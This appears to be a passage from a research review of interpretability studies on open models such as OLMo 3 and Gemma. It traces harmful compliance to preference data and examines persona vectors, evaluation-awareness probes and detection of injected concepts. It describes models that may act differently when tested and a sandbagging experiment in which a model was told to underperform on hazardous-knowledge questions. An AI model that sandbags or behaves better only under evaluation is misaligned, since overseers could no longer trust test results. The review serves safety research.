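b = average of [a(DPO model's response) − a(SFT model's response)]

dᵢ = a(preferred answer in pair i) − a(rejected answer in pair i)

Here a is the average activation over a response, always computed with the SFT model. They averaged b over 150 prompts on which the SFT model refused and the DPO model complied. They then ranked the training pairs by the cosine similarity between b and dᵢ. A high score means that the preference in that pair resembles the change seen in the model.

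In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer typically complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected answer refused. In the lowest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer typically refused and the rejected one complied, so the dataset contained training examples for both behaviors. As with Tülu 3, GPT-4o graded the answers, which came from 20 models. It may have scored answers higher for following detailed formatting instructions, even when refusing would have been better.

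To test whether these pairs caused the change, Goodfire edited the data and repeated DPO from the same SFT checkpoint.

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful responses | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% | slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
| Swap preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% | the same, plus slightly worse mathematics |
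| Remove all pairs involving four of the 20 source models | 84% | no significant change in mathematics |

Removing random pairs served as a control. The 30,000 pairs are only 8% of the dataset, so the result shows that a small part of the data caused much of the behaviour. The result for the four source models is harder to interpret, because Xiao and Aranguri ranked the source models in four ways and each identified a different set of four. The 84% figure is for the most effective set, so it doesn't establish that those models in particular caused the behaviour.

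The ranking cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for having GPT-5-mini judge every pair. But those two methods did better when only a small number of pairs were removed. Success on refusal may not extend to other behaviours. Rosser and Lee tried variants of the ranking method and several other methods on OLMo 3's SFT data, and for most behaviours none of them beat deleting documents at random.

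The study needed the SFT checkpoint to show that the behaviour appeared during DPO, the individual preference pairs to find likely causes, and the training recipe to test those causes. Leon Bergen worked on a later Goodfire study of OLMo 3's data. He told Ai2 (2026), which develops OLMo, that his team "didn't have to guess which parts of the pipeline contributed" to an effect.

That later study, Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026), also ran the cross-check in the other direction by using open data to train models built on Llama 3.1. The data came mainly from Dolci, the preference dataset used to train OLMo 3, though a 70B model was trained on the Tülu 3 preference data. DPO improved the models' general performance but made them more likely to answer harmful requests. The team traced part of this increase to pairs in which a harmful request was presented as fiction and the answer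 marked as preferred complied with it. Training on a corrected version of the data gave similar gains in performance without the loss of safety.

Both studies come from a company that sells tools for this kind of analysis. Sun, Conmy and Engels provide separate evidence in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*. They measured the values that OLMo 3 7B Instruct expressed at different training stages and found that safety-related values increased during SFT and decreased during DPO. The pattern appears in two generations of OLMo, and Goodfire's experiments reproduced the loss of safety on Llama's weights. Since Llama had different pretraining, the preference data are a more likely cause than anything peculiar to OLMo's base models.

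## Directions for character traits and for being tested

Researchers have found directions in weight-only chat models for character traits, such as flattery, and for the difference between a test and ordinary use. These models had all gone through post-training, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the directions came from pretraining or post-training. The answer from OLMo 3's public checkpoints is fairly clear for traits but much less certain for tests.

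### How persona vectors work

Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits, using chat models from the Qwen and Llama families. They had a model answer the same questions under two kinds of system prompt (instructions that come before the conversation), one asking it to show a trait, such as evil, and the other asking for the opposite. A second model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the team kept only coherent answers that followed the instruction. The persona vector is the average activation over answers showing the trait minus the average over answers showing its opposite. The refusal direction is also a difference between two averages, but it uses activations on the prompt instead of on the model's own answers. Because the method needs coherent answers, it can't find a persona vector in a model that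 doesn't yet write coherent text.

Base models don't reliably follow system prompts, so Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted the method. They described a character named Alex as, for example, cruel or kind, then had the model continue an opening such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". They tested each vector on 20 new openings that gave no hint of Alex's character, and measured how much steering raised the trait score. The steering rule was

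h ← h + c · m · v/‖v‖

where h is the activation, v is the persona vector, m is the average length of the steered model's activations, and c sets the strength. The factor m matters because activations change greatly in length during pretraining, so a fixed push would be strong at one checkpoint and weak at another. For most traits in OLMo 3, c was 0.5, which means the added vector was half as long as a typical activation. GPT-4.1-mini did the scoring, and two human raters agreed with it about 91% of the time on pairs of texts with very different scores.

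### Trait directions appear early in pretraining

The team studied four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens. Steering first worked after about 0.22% of the training run, or roughly 13 billion tokens. Before that, the model's text was incoherent or did not express the trait. This figure marks when steering starts to work, so the directions may have formed earlier.

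Steering towards evil had close to its maximum effect almost as soon as the team could measure it, while steering towards humour barely worked even at the end of pretraining. Given an opening about Alex's business competitors at 21 billion tokens, the unsteered model wrote that he made products nobody else could. With the evil vector added, it wrote that the only way to get rid of the competitors was to kill them.

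As a control, Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered with random vectors of the same length, and with vectors computed after randomly swapping the labels of the two kinds of text. The real vectors had effects 3 to 10 times larger, so steering a half-trained model in an arbitrary direction does not make it write malicious text.

These controls do not show that the early vector represents a character trait. Stories about a cruel Alex contain more killing and stealing than stories about a kind one, so the vector could just make violent words more likely, and the scoring model would still give higher evil scores. Differences in wording were enough for harmfulness probes to succeed on an untrained model. Researchers could test this by computing a vector from violent and peaceful news reports that contain no evil characters. If that vector steered the 13-billion-token checkpoint just as well, the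 early direction would be better described as one for violent content.

Neither post-training nor the instruction data in OLMo 3's midtraining mix can have created the early direction, whatever it represents, because both came trillions of tokens later.

### From the base model to the finished model

The team then tested whether directions from pretraining still work after post-training, using vectors from base checkpoints to steer the SFT, DPO and final RLVR versions of the model. Even vectors from very early checkpoints steered the final model towards the trait, and vectors from later checkpoints generally worked better. In Du's work on refusal, by contrast, directions from base models transferred poorly.

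Post-training changed how strongly the model responded to steering. Impoliteness became harder to steer after SFT, probably because the example answers are polite. Evil and sycophancy became easier to steer after SFT and harder after DPO, and RLVR made little further difference. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that steering toward evil had more effect after SFT because vectors are easier to extract from instruction-tuned models. That can't explain the transfer results, where every vector came from a base checkpoint. The prompts may also have caused the change, since the base model continued stories about Alex while the post-trained models answered in their chat format. The change from SFT to DPO is more informative because the format stayed the same.

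DPO made OLMo 3 harder to steer towards evil, while Sun, Conmy and Engels found that DPO weakened the same model's safety-related values. These results are compatible because a model can comply with a harmful request without adopting a malicious character.

The directions also changed during pretraining. The earliest usable vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity near 0, so the early and late vectors are related but far from identical.

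Changing the prompts moved the direction almost as much. The team also built vectors for evil from short dialogues and from stories. The finished base model's evil score was below 2 without steering, and the table shows how many points each vector added to it.

| Vector built from | Tested on descriptions of Alex | Tested on dialogues | Tested on stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| descriptions of Alex | +11.2 | +21.5 | +6.7 |
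| dialogues | +8.8 | +18.8 | +3.7 |
| stories | +7.7 | +25.5 | +5.8 |

Every vector worked on every kind of text, although the weakest result (+3.7) was not statistically significant. The vector from stories did better on dialogues than the vector from dialogues. But the cosine similarities between the three vectors were all below 0.5, and the vectors produced different kinds of evil. For example, the dialogue vector very rarely produced sadism and more often produced harm in the name of a moral cause.

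OLMo 3 therefore seems to have several overlapping directions that can make its text more evil. This weakens the claim that one direction survives from early pretraining to the finished model, but the steering results do support the claim that a direction with this effect exists at every stage.

### The repeat on Apertus

Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the study on 15 checkpoints of Apertus 8B, which has different training data and a different tokenizer. Persona vectors worked at the earliest checkpoint and generally transferred to the Instruct model. The three ways of building an evil vector again gave directions with similarities below 0.5.

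The earliest Apertus checkpoint comes after 210 billion tokens, which is 1.4% of the training run and about 16 times as much text as OLMo 3 had seen when steering first worked. The Apertus results therefore support the claim that trait directions exist in base models, but they can't confirm how early those directions form.

Evil vectors from checkpoints before about 13 trillion tokens, which covers most of pretraining, had almost no effect on Apertus Instruct, a clearly weaker result than in OLMo 3. Humour was easier to steer in Apertus than in OLMo 3. The team chose steering strengths separately for each model and trait, and used a weaker setting for evil at early Apertus checkpoints to keep the text coherent, so the effect sizes aren't directly comparable.

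These results and the original work on Qwen and Llama make trait directions a good candidate for a general mechanism. How well a direction from pretraining survives later training seems to depend on the trait and the recipe used.

### Earlier studies of evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness usually refers to a model's internal distinction between tests and ordinary use. It matters for safety because test results would be misleading if the model behaved better during tests.

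Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for this distinction in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They used a question about whether the model knew it was undergoing an evaluation, and subtracted the activation at the answer "No" from the activation at the answer "Yes" to get a direction. Used as a probe, this direction separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions and 0.584 for prompt length alone.

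The steering results were much weaker. The team told the model to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the probes recovered less than 5% of the loss, while adding a sentence about being in deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. Information about deployment evidently affects the model, but the model may not use that information through the probe direction.

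Nguyen and colleagues also steered with features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many simpler directions. The best feature recovered 25% of the lost accuracy, but a feature for Japanese emoticons, included as an unrelated control, recovered about 22%. So steering can change behaviour for reasons unrelated to a direction's label.

Later studies disagreed about how this signal changes with model size. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models from four families and reported that the signal grows with size as a power law. They left Qwen out of the main analysis because its results were anomalous, which they linked to reports that Qwen had seen benchmark data in training. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*,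 Manek (2026) used the same contrast pairs and test prompts on 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen2.5, and found no power law. The table gives some of the results, and its last column shows how often a model was right when asked directly whether a prompt came from a test, where guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Best AUROC | Position of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.79 | 97% of the way through | 48% |
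| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.69 | 56% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.73 | 3% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.76 | 89% | 77% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.59 | 30% | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.87 | 38% | 51% |

The smallest Llama model had the strongest probe signal but could not answer the question better than chance, though only 60% of its answers were in a usable form. The best layer for probing was at the end of the network in small Qwen models and at the beginning in large ones. This difference makes it doubtful that the probes find the same mechanism in every model.

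Manek checked for two simple signs that the models had memorized the test prompts and found neither. This makes data contamination a less likely explanation for the odd Qwen results, but researchers can search the training data for the prompts directly only if a model's data is public.

### The same probe in six models

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared two fully open models, OLMo 3 7B and 32B, with Qwen3 8B and 32B, Gemma 4 31B, and Nemotron 49B, which Nvidia built from Llama 3.3. They computed the direction from 16 pairs of prompts written by Hua and colleagues (2025). The prompts in each pair differ only in wording such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". They subtracted the average last-token activation for the evaluator prompts from the average for the real-user prompts, so a low score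 means that a prompt looks like a test.

The team then tested the direction on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, and 100 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer of every model, while random directions stayed near 0.5. The direction came from prompts unrelated to either dataset, so this result is better evidence than one from a probe fitted directly to them.

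This is still weak evidence that the models recognise a test. MASK prompts often assign the model a role and put it under pressure to mislead someone, while WildChat prompts are mostly ordinary requests. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the two sources differ in topic, style and length, but argue that this shouldn't matter much because the 16 pairs used to build the direction hold style and content fixed. Even so, the direction may respond to these differences in the test prompts. For example, a direction built from the words "evaluator" and "user" might also track formal and casual language. Comparisons with random directions can't rule this out. A better control would be a direction built from an unrelated but meaningful contrast, such as formal and casual versions of the same request.

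AUROC also fell below 0.5 at several layers, especially in the OLMo models. At those layers, the direction tended to rate the benchmark prompts as more like real use than the real conversations were. In Nemotron, the normal method worked only in the first few layers. When the team averaged over all the tokens in a prompt instead, AUROC was about 0.3 in the middle and later layers. They had set the cut-off for classifying prompts using two other benchmarks, one of mathematics problems and one of questions that invite common misconceptions, and with that cut-off the classification of MASK was reversed. A direction for being tested should give the same sign for every kind of test, so the direction in those layers probably tracks something else that differs between the benchmarks.

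This also affects comparisons with earlier work. Chaudhary and colleagues measured how far AUROC was from 0.5 in either direction, so an AUROC of 0.3 would count as just as successful as 0.7.

### Test directions across OLMo 3's training stages

Heidari and colleagues repeated the experiment on four stages of both OLMo 3 models: base, SFT, DPO and Think (the finished reasoning model). The probe already worked to some extent on the base models, improved clearly after SFT and changed little after that.

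They also compared the directions themselves across stages. This comparison is meaningful because each stage starts from the previous stage's weights, so activations at different stages share roughly the same coordinates.

| Directions compared | OLMo 3 7B | OLMo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, DPO and Think with one another | at least 0.998 | at least 0.998 |
| Base with the later stages | 0.72 | 0.83 |

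A cosine similarity of 0.998 means an angle of less than 4 degrees, while 0.72 and 0.83 mean about 44 and 34 degrees. SFT therefore changed the direction considerably, and DPO and reinforcement learning barely changed it. This suggests that pretraining produces some version of the distinction and SFT reshapes it.

Some of this pattern may be unrelated to tests. SFT also teaches a model its chat format, which could change the activation at the last token of any prompt. DPO and reinforcement learning may change the weights so little that almost every direction stays the same. Researchers could check this by computing a direction for an unrelated contrast, such as cats and dogs, at all four stages. If its similarities were also near 0.72 and 0.998, those figures would only reflect how much each stage changes the model in general.

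The steering results depend on model size. The team added the direction at different layers and had GPT-5.4 score each answer for signs of awareness of being tested, from 0 (none) to 3 (the answer changes because of the test). In the 7B model, the peak effect grew at each successive stage, reaching about 0.7 points in the Think model. The 32B model doesn't fit the abstract's claim that steering effects grow at every stage. Its peak effect was highest in the base model, fell after SFT, stayed about the same after DPO and partly recovered in the Think model, to about 0.2 points.

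The strongest effect in the 32B model was smaller than the weakest of the 7B model's peaks. The team scored layers throughout the 7B model but only layers 22 to 40 of the 32B model, so they may have missed more responsive layers in the larger model.

In both sizes, steering affected a scattered set of layers in the base model and a narrower, more stable set after SFT, which fits the idea that SFT makes the distinction more organised. However, the direction came partly from the phrase "AI evaluator", so strong steering along it might make a model mention evaluators without changing how it recognises a test. The team ran random-direction controls for the probe but describes none for steering, and the emoticon result in Llama shows why such controls would help.

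### What the models write about being tested

If the direction tracks whether a model treats a prompt as a test, the model should mention a test more often on prompts that score as more test-like. Heidari and colleagues checked this on 1,000 MASK prompts with three answers each. Mentions were rare, and at least 93.9% of each model's answers scored 0 for mentioning a test. The table gives the share that scored above 0 at each stage of OLMo 3.

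| Model | Base | SFT | DPO | Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.9% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 6.1% |

Across all six models and every layer, the rank correlation between the probe's score and the judge's score stayed below 0.19. In four of the models, the highest correlation was no better than that of random directions. OLMo 3 7B did slightly better than its random baseline, at 0.159 compared with 0.124.

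Part of this weakness comes from the rarity of mentions. If a share p of the answers score above 0 and a perfect probe ranks all of them ahead of the rest, the rank correlation is still only about

√(3p(1 − p))

For OLMo 3 7B, p is 0.032 and the maximum possible value is about 0.31, so 0.159 is roughly half the maximum. For Nemotron, the maximum is about 0.07. The baseline is also strict, because it takes the best of ten random directions. These results provide very little evidence of a link between the probe and the text, though they don't prove that the two are unrelated.

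The scoring method adds more uncertainty. A second version of the judge, with a looser 0-to-100 scale, gave positive scores to 57–67% of answers from the post-trained OLMo models, compared with 3–6% under the stricter scale. The looser judge often gave nearly full marks to reasoning about an assigned role. Of 80 answers that it scored highly and the stricter judge scored 0, only four explicitly mentioned an evaluation.

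Other researchers traced these mentions to OLMo's training data. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) gave checkpoints of the 32B model 444 safety prompts, mostly harmful requests and attempts to get around refusals. At the end of pretraining, about 1.2% of the model's written reasoning mentioned a possible test. Mentions were much more common during SFT, dropped sharply after DPO, and then rose by about half on average between the first and last RLVR checkpoints.

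The SFT data likely explain the initial rise. DeepSeek-R1, a weight-only reasoning model, wrote the example responses, and 21% of its responses to 6,735 safety prompts mentioned a possible test. OLMo 3 may therefore have learned to talk about tests by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Outsiders can trace the behavior to these examples but no further, because they can't inspect DeepSeek-R1's training data.

The drop after DPO is harder to explain. For the same prompts, 8% of the preferred answers and 1.6% of the rejected ones mentioned a test. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that mentions fell because 8% is lower than 21%. But a commenter on their post pointed out that DPO trains on the difference between preferred and rejected answers, so these pairs should make mentions more likely. The preferred answers may differ in some other way that discourages mentions. Also, the datasets Bharadwaj and Kirk analysed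 are labelled 7B, while the checkpoints were 32B.

Heidari and colleagues found that the probe direction hardly moved between SFT and the finished model, while Bharadwaj and Kirk found that mentions of tests fell and then rose. The two studies used different prompts, but together they suggest that later training can change how often a model mentions tests without changing this direction.

*OLMo-3-32B SFT*, a release by cbai-eval-awareness, repeats the first 100 steps of SFT with the original data in the original order and provides checkpoints every 25 steps. Because the recipe is open, researchers could rerun these steps without any example that mentions a test. If the model still rarely mentioned tests but the direction still rotated away from the base model's, the direction's change during SFT would have a different cause from the change in what the model writes.

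### One direction or similar classifiers

So far, the results agree across model families mainly for probes. The same 16 pairs give a direction in each model that separates the same two sets of prompts. Researchers can't compare OLMo's direction with Qwen's by cosine similarity because the two models don't share coordinates. Steering increased mentions of tests in both OLMo models and in Qwen3 8B, but Qwen3 32B responded irregularly and sometimes returned empty answers. The team didn't steer Gemma or Nemotron.

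Nobody has shown that different ways of finding the direction agree, even within one model. Nguyen and colleagues used answers to a question about evaluation, while Heidari and colleagues used descriptions of the person talking to the model. Researchers could compute both directions in the same OLMo 3 checkpoint and compare them. A low cosine similarity would not be enough to show that the methods disagree, because the three evil vectors also had low similarity to one another, yet each could steer the model on the others' prompts.

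A stronger test would use two versions of the same request, matched in length and style, one with clear signs of a benchmark and one with signs of real use. Both directions should separate the versions. Patching the activation along either direction from the benchmark version into the real-use version should also change the model's behavior, such as whether it refuses, and not just whether it mentions a test. If that worked in both OLMo and Qwen, it would be good evidence of a shared mechanism. If only the probes agreed, the simpler explanation would be that both models encode similar differences in wording.

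## Detecting a planted concept: from Gemma 3 to OLMo 3.1

Some researchers have tested whether a model can tell that someone is steering it. They add a vector for a concept such as bread to the model's activations and ask whether it detects an "injected thought". Some chat models answer yes more often when there is an injection than when there isn't. Researchers first found this in Claude, whose weights Anthropic does not release, and other teams repeated the result on Gemma, Qwen and Llama. OLMo 3.1's checkpoints from different training stages then let researchers find which part of post-training was responsible for this behavior.

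### The experiment

The design comes from Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To get a vector for bread, the researcher records the activation at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average for the same prompt with other words:

v = a(bread) − average of a(other words)

In the test prompt, the researcher tells the model that they can inject thoughts into it and will do so on half of the trials, then asks whether it detects a thought and, if so, what the thought is about. On injected trials, the researcher adds α · v at one layer from just before the question until the end of the answer, and α sets the strength of the injection.

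Naming the concept is less surprising than detecting the injection, because steering a model towards bread makes it more likely to write "bread" anyway. But the vector for bread has no obvious connection with the idea of an injection, so a correct "yes" needs another explanation. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported a thought before it named the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from the odd word in its own answer.

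The later studies rely on two rates and the difference between them:

detection rate = P(model reports a thought | concept injected)

false positive rate = P(model reports a thought | nothing injected)

discrimination = detection rate − false positive rate

A model that always answers yes has a detection rate of 100% and a discrimination of zero.

### From Claude to Gemma and Qwen

Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept on about 20% of trials at the best layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the network. The production Claude models gave no false positives in 100 trials. When Lindsey injected the vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often. Base models often reported thoughts that nobody had injected, and none detected injected concepts at a rate above its false positive rate. This suggested that post-training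 matters, but outsiders can't examine Claude's post-training.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), including Lindsey, moved the experiment to models with public weights. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, injecting each of 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62 in 100 trials. The average detection rate was about 38%, with no false positives.

Detection rates varied widely around the average. Gemma reported a thought on every trial for garlic and on 97% of trials for trees, but never for silk or mirrors. The detection rate was zero for 63 of the 500 concepts. In some failed trials, the injection still influenced the response. In one trial with mirrors, the model denied detecting anything and then began to discuss the limits of self-perception.

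Qwen3 235B had a higher detection rate than Gemma on the same main prompt, and neither model had false positives. Both also had none on two variants of the prompt, one stating that injections were rare and one inviting the model to talk about any concept if it detected nothing. The second variant matters because a model steered towards bread might otherwise answer yes only because that answer leads to mentioning bread.

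The result depends on the setting. When the prompt didn't explain injections and only asked whether the model noticed anything unusual, both models detected injected concepts less often and gave more false positives. Gemma also made false reports when the test took the form of a story. The trial number can matter too. The team used trials 1 to 10 for its measurements, and found that the label "Trial 30" reliably made Gemma report a thought about apples.

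### The circuit in Gemma

Macar and colleagues then looked for the components that produce the answer. The MLP at layer 45 made a substantial difference, while no single attention head did. When they left the injection in place but replaced this MLP's output with its average from runs without an injection, detection fell from 39% to 24%. It was also the only component that clearly increased detection when they patched its output from an injected run into a normal one.

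They used transcoders to look inside the MLPs. A transcoder approximates an MLP with many features, each active on a fairly specific kind of text. Google has published transcoders for Gemma 3. The team ranked the features by how strongly they favoured "No" over "Yes" as the next word, and called the top 200 "gates". The highest-ranked gate normally responds to text that leads up to an emphatic "no".

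This gate is most active without an injection. Its activity falls as the injection gets stronger, whether the researcher adds or subtracts the concept vector. Resetting the gates to their normal values during an injection cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Conversely, when the team injected nothing but set the gates to their values from injected runs, the model reported a thought on up to 25% of trials. The gates therefore have a large causal effect on the answer, but don't fully account for it.

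A gate has to respond to thousands of possible vectors, and to both signs of the same vector. Features in earlier layers make this possible. The team calls them evidence carriers. Each becomes more active as the injection grows in one particular direction, and together they suppress the gate. A simplified formula for the two stages is

gate = max(0, c − Σ wᵢ · max(0, dᵢ · v))

where v is the injected vector, dᵢ is the direction to which carrier i responds, wᵢ is how strongly that carrier suppresses the gate, and c is the gate's normal activity. If some carriers respond to a direction and others to its opposite, an injection with either sign lowers the gate. A single linear feature couldn't do this, because it would rise for one sign and fall for the other.

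Some carriers are specific to a concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds when the concept is granite. Others respond to many concepts and are normally active on interjections and other informal transitions.

The evidence for the carriers is less direct than for the gates, because there are hundreds of thousands of them. Resetting 441,000 carriers lowered detection from 38.6% to 13.8%, but resetting that many features may come close to undoing the injection. More specific evidence comes from the top gate, whose activity roughly doubled when the team reset its carriers but barely changed when they reset weakly connected features.

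In Gemma's base model, the gates responded much less to injections, and no single MLP stood out. The team concludes that post-training develops the circuit. But they read the base model's features with transcoders trained on the chat model, which may fit the base model less well. The base model also didn't distinguish injected trials from normal ones, so disabling an MLP could not have reduced an ability that was already missing.

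### The first checkpoint that discriminates

The base Gemma 3 model reported a thought on about 40% of injected trials and 42% of normal ones, while the final model distinguishes between them well. Google released only the base and final versions, so the change could have come from any part of post-training. OLMo 3.1 32B has a checkpoint for every stage.

Macar and colleagues tested the base, SFT, DPO and final Instruct checkpoints with Lindsey's 50 original concepts, injected at layer 25. The base model had a high false positive rate, as in Gemma. The SFT model did too, and it reported thoughts more often without an injection than with one (discrimination of −11.5 points). The DPO checkpoint was the first to discriminate, with a false positive rate of about zero and discrimination of +9.8 points, so it reported a thought on roughly one injected trial in ten.

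The negative score for the SFT model is probably a side effect of the scoring. The AI judge counted incoherent answers as "no", and strong injections make some answers incoherent. A model that says "yes" regardless of the injection would then have fewer "yes" answers counted on injected trials.

The OLMo results therefore replicate the contrast between base and chat models and narrow the change down to one training stage. But the ability is weak in this model. The DPO checkpoint both detected and named the concept on only 3.5% of injected trials, compared with about 20% for Claude Opus 4.1.

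### What in preference training produces it

The official checkpoints show when the change happened but not what caused it, because DPO differs from SFT in its data, its loss function and its use of rejected answers. Since the SFT checkpoint and the preference data are public, the team could repeat DPO and vary these differences one at a time. They trained a small set of added weights on 5,000 preference pairs drawn at random from OLMo's dataset, and tested every version at the same layer and strength.

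| Training | Discrimination (points) | Detected and named |
|---|---|---|
| Official SFT checkpoint | −11.5 | 1.7% |
| Official DPO checkpoint | +9.8 | 3.5% |
| Standard DPO | +14.4 | 7.0% |
| Another loss that compares the two answers | +14.3 | 6.8% |
| DPO without the frozen copy | +12.8 | 5.8% |
| Standard DPO on the base model, skipping SFT | +8.4 | 2.4% |
| DPO with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 | 3.6% |
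| SFT on the preferred answers | −13.5 | 4.6% |
| SFT on the preferred answers, with a penalty for drifting from the frozen copy | −15.6 | 4.8% |
| SFT on the rejected answers | −16.2 | 4.6% |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 | 1.0% |

Apart from the official checkpoints and the run on the base model, every row starts from the SFT checkpoint.

The model has to learn from the contrast between a better and a worse answer, since SFT on the preferred answers alone left it as indiscriminate as before. The exact loss matters less, because DPO worked without its frozen copy, and so did a very different loss that also compares the two answers. The direction of the preference matters too, since reversing it gave the worst result in the table.

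The shuffled run complicates this a little because, even with random preferences, it ended about 12 points above the SFT checkpoint, nearly half the gain from standard DPO. A score near zero can mean that a model says yes equally often with and without an injection, or that it has almost stopped saying yes. Some of DPO's benefit may therefore come from making the model less likely to report thoughts at all, and the rest may require consistent preferences.

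The last column is an imperfect measure of detection. The model trained with SFT on the preferred answers reported the injection and named the concept correctly on 4.6% of injected trials, more than the official DPO model. But it also made many false reports, and some of its correct answers were probably false reports in which the injection supplied the right word.

The result also depends on β, the constant in the DPO formula. Discrimination was +14.4 points with β at 0.1, but only +5.8 at 0.01 and −0.3 at 0.5.

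No single kind of data is necessary. The team removed each of eight domains in turn, including safety, code, mathematics and multilingual text, and discrimination stayed between +8.3 and +14.2 points. They also trained on each domain alone:

| Only domain in the preference data | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|
| Multilingual | +14.9 |
| General | +11.9 |
| Instruction following | +10.5 |
| Science | +8.7 |
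| Code | +8.3 |
| Mathematics | +7.8 |
| Language tasks | +6.5 |
| Safety | +3.8 |

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes these results inconsistently. Its main text says that every domain is sufficient, but an appendix caption says that none is. All eight scores are positive, but the safety score has a stated uncertainty of 2.7 points, so it could be close to zero. Preferences about code or mathematics are unlikely to teach a model much about injected thoughts, but they may change something more general about how it decides between yes and no. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not identify how post-training produces the ability.

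### Taking the recipe back to Gemma

If DPO is the missing step, applying it to Gemma's base model should produce something like Google's chat model. The team tested this with the same small-scale training and three values of β.

| Gemma 3 27B | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|
| Base model | −2.7 |
| DPO, β = 0.005 | +4.6 |
| DPO, β = 0.01 | +3.2 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | −4.9 |
| Google's chat model | +38.2 |

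The best run took the base model from no discrimination to a little, which supports the claim that preference training helps in more than one model family. Its score was only about an eighth of Gemma's. The value of β that worked best for OLMo made Gemma slightly worse.

In OLMo, the same 5,000 training pairs gave a better score than the official DPO checkpoint, so the small number of pairs is not an obvious explanation for the gap of nearly 34 points. Skipping SFT may explain part of it, but in OLMo, DPO on the base model scored only 6 points lower than DPO on the SFT model. The same comparison can't be made in Gemma because Google has not released an SFT checkpoint. The team concludes that Google's recipe includes further stages or data that they can't replicate.

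Other experiments show how much a little extra training can change the score. The team trained a single vector, added at layer 29 of Gemma on every prompt, to make the model answer the injection question correctly. Detection rose by 75 points on concepts left out of the training, with no false positives. However, the vector didn't improve self-knowledge in general. With it, Gemma correctly recognised text that someone else had written into its answer 16% of the time, down from 36%.

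Chat models also learn to deny having thoughts, which could hide an ability to detect planted concepts. Removing the refusal direction raised Gemma's detection rate from 11% to 64% at a lower injection strength, with 7% false positives. The team also fine-tuned five chat models on about 1,000 preference pairs. The preferred answers affirmed some functional counterpart to human inner states, while the rejected answers emphasized the model's distance from humans. Discrimination improved in all five models, most in Gemma and Qwen2.5 14B and least in OLMo 3.1. If trained denial were the main reason for OLMo's low score, OLMo should have improved the most.

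### The circuit remains untested in OLMo

The OLMo experiments cover the behaviour and the training stage at which it appears. The team did not trace gates or evidence carriers in OLMo, and they say they concentrated on Gemma because its transcoders were public. OLMo's training is better documented, but Gemma has better tools for examining its internals, so the claim that DPO creates the circuit combines a difference in gates between Gemma's base and chat models with the finding that the behaviour appears with DPO in OLMo. OLMo could be using other components to give the same answers.

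The experiment that picked out layer 45 in Gemma doesn't need transcoders. It only requires replacing one MLP's output at a time, so researchers could repeat it on OLMo's SFT and DPO checkpoints. If one MLP about 70% of the way through the DPO model stood out, as in Gemma, they could train a transcoder for that layer alone. Gates that appeared there between SFT and DPO would be good evidence of a shared circuit. If no MLP stood out, the two models would agree only in their behaviour.

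Two other weight-only models show a hint of something like the gates. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, examined trials where Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B wrongly denied an injection. They converted the activations after each layer into probabilities for the next word. In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in runs without an injection, but the last layers then suppressed "yes". This fits a late mechanism that favours "no", though they did not disable any components to find it.

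### Whether a yes means detection

Subtracting false positives corrects for a model's usual tendency to answer yes, but not for one that the injection creates. Lindsey's unrelated questions addressed this problem, but they looked quite different from the main prompt. Lederman and Mahowald used controls that were closer to it. They first reproduced the basic result with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen detected 54% of injections and Llama 32%, and neither gave a false positive in a few dozen runs without an injection.

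They then changed the question but kept the form of the prompt, including the statement that half of the trials would be controls. During strong injections at layer 30, Qwen answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it had hands it could feel, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates are lower than those for the real question at the same layer. Qwen still almost always said no to ordinary questions without this framing, such as whether penguins live at the North Pole.

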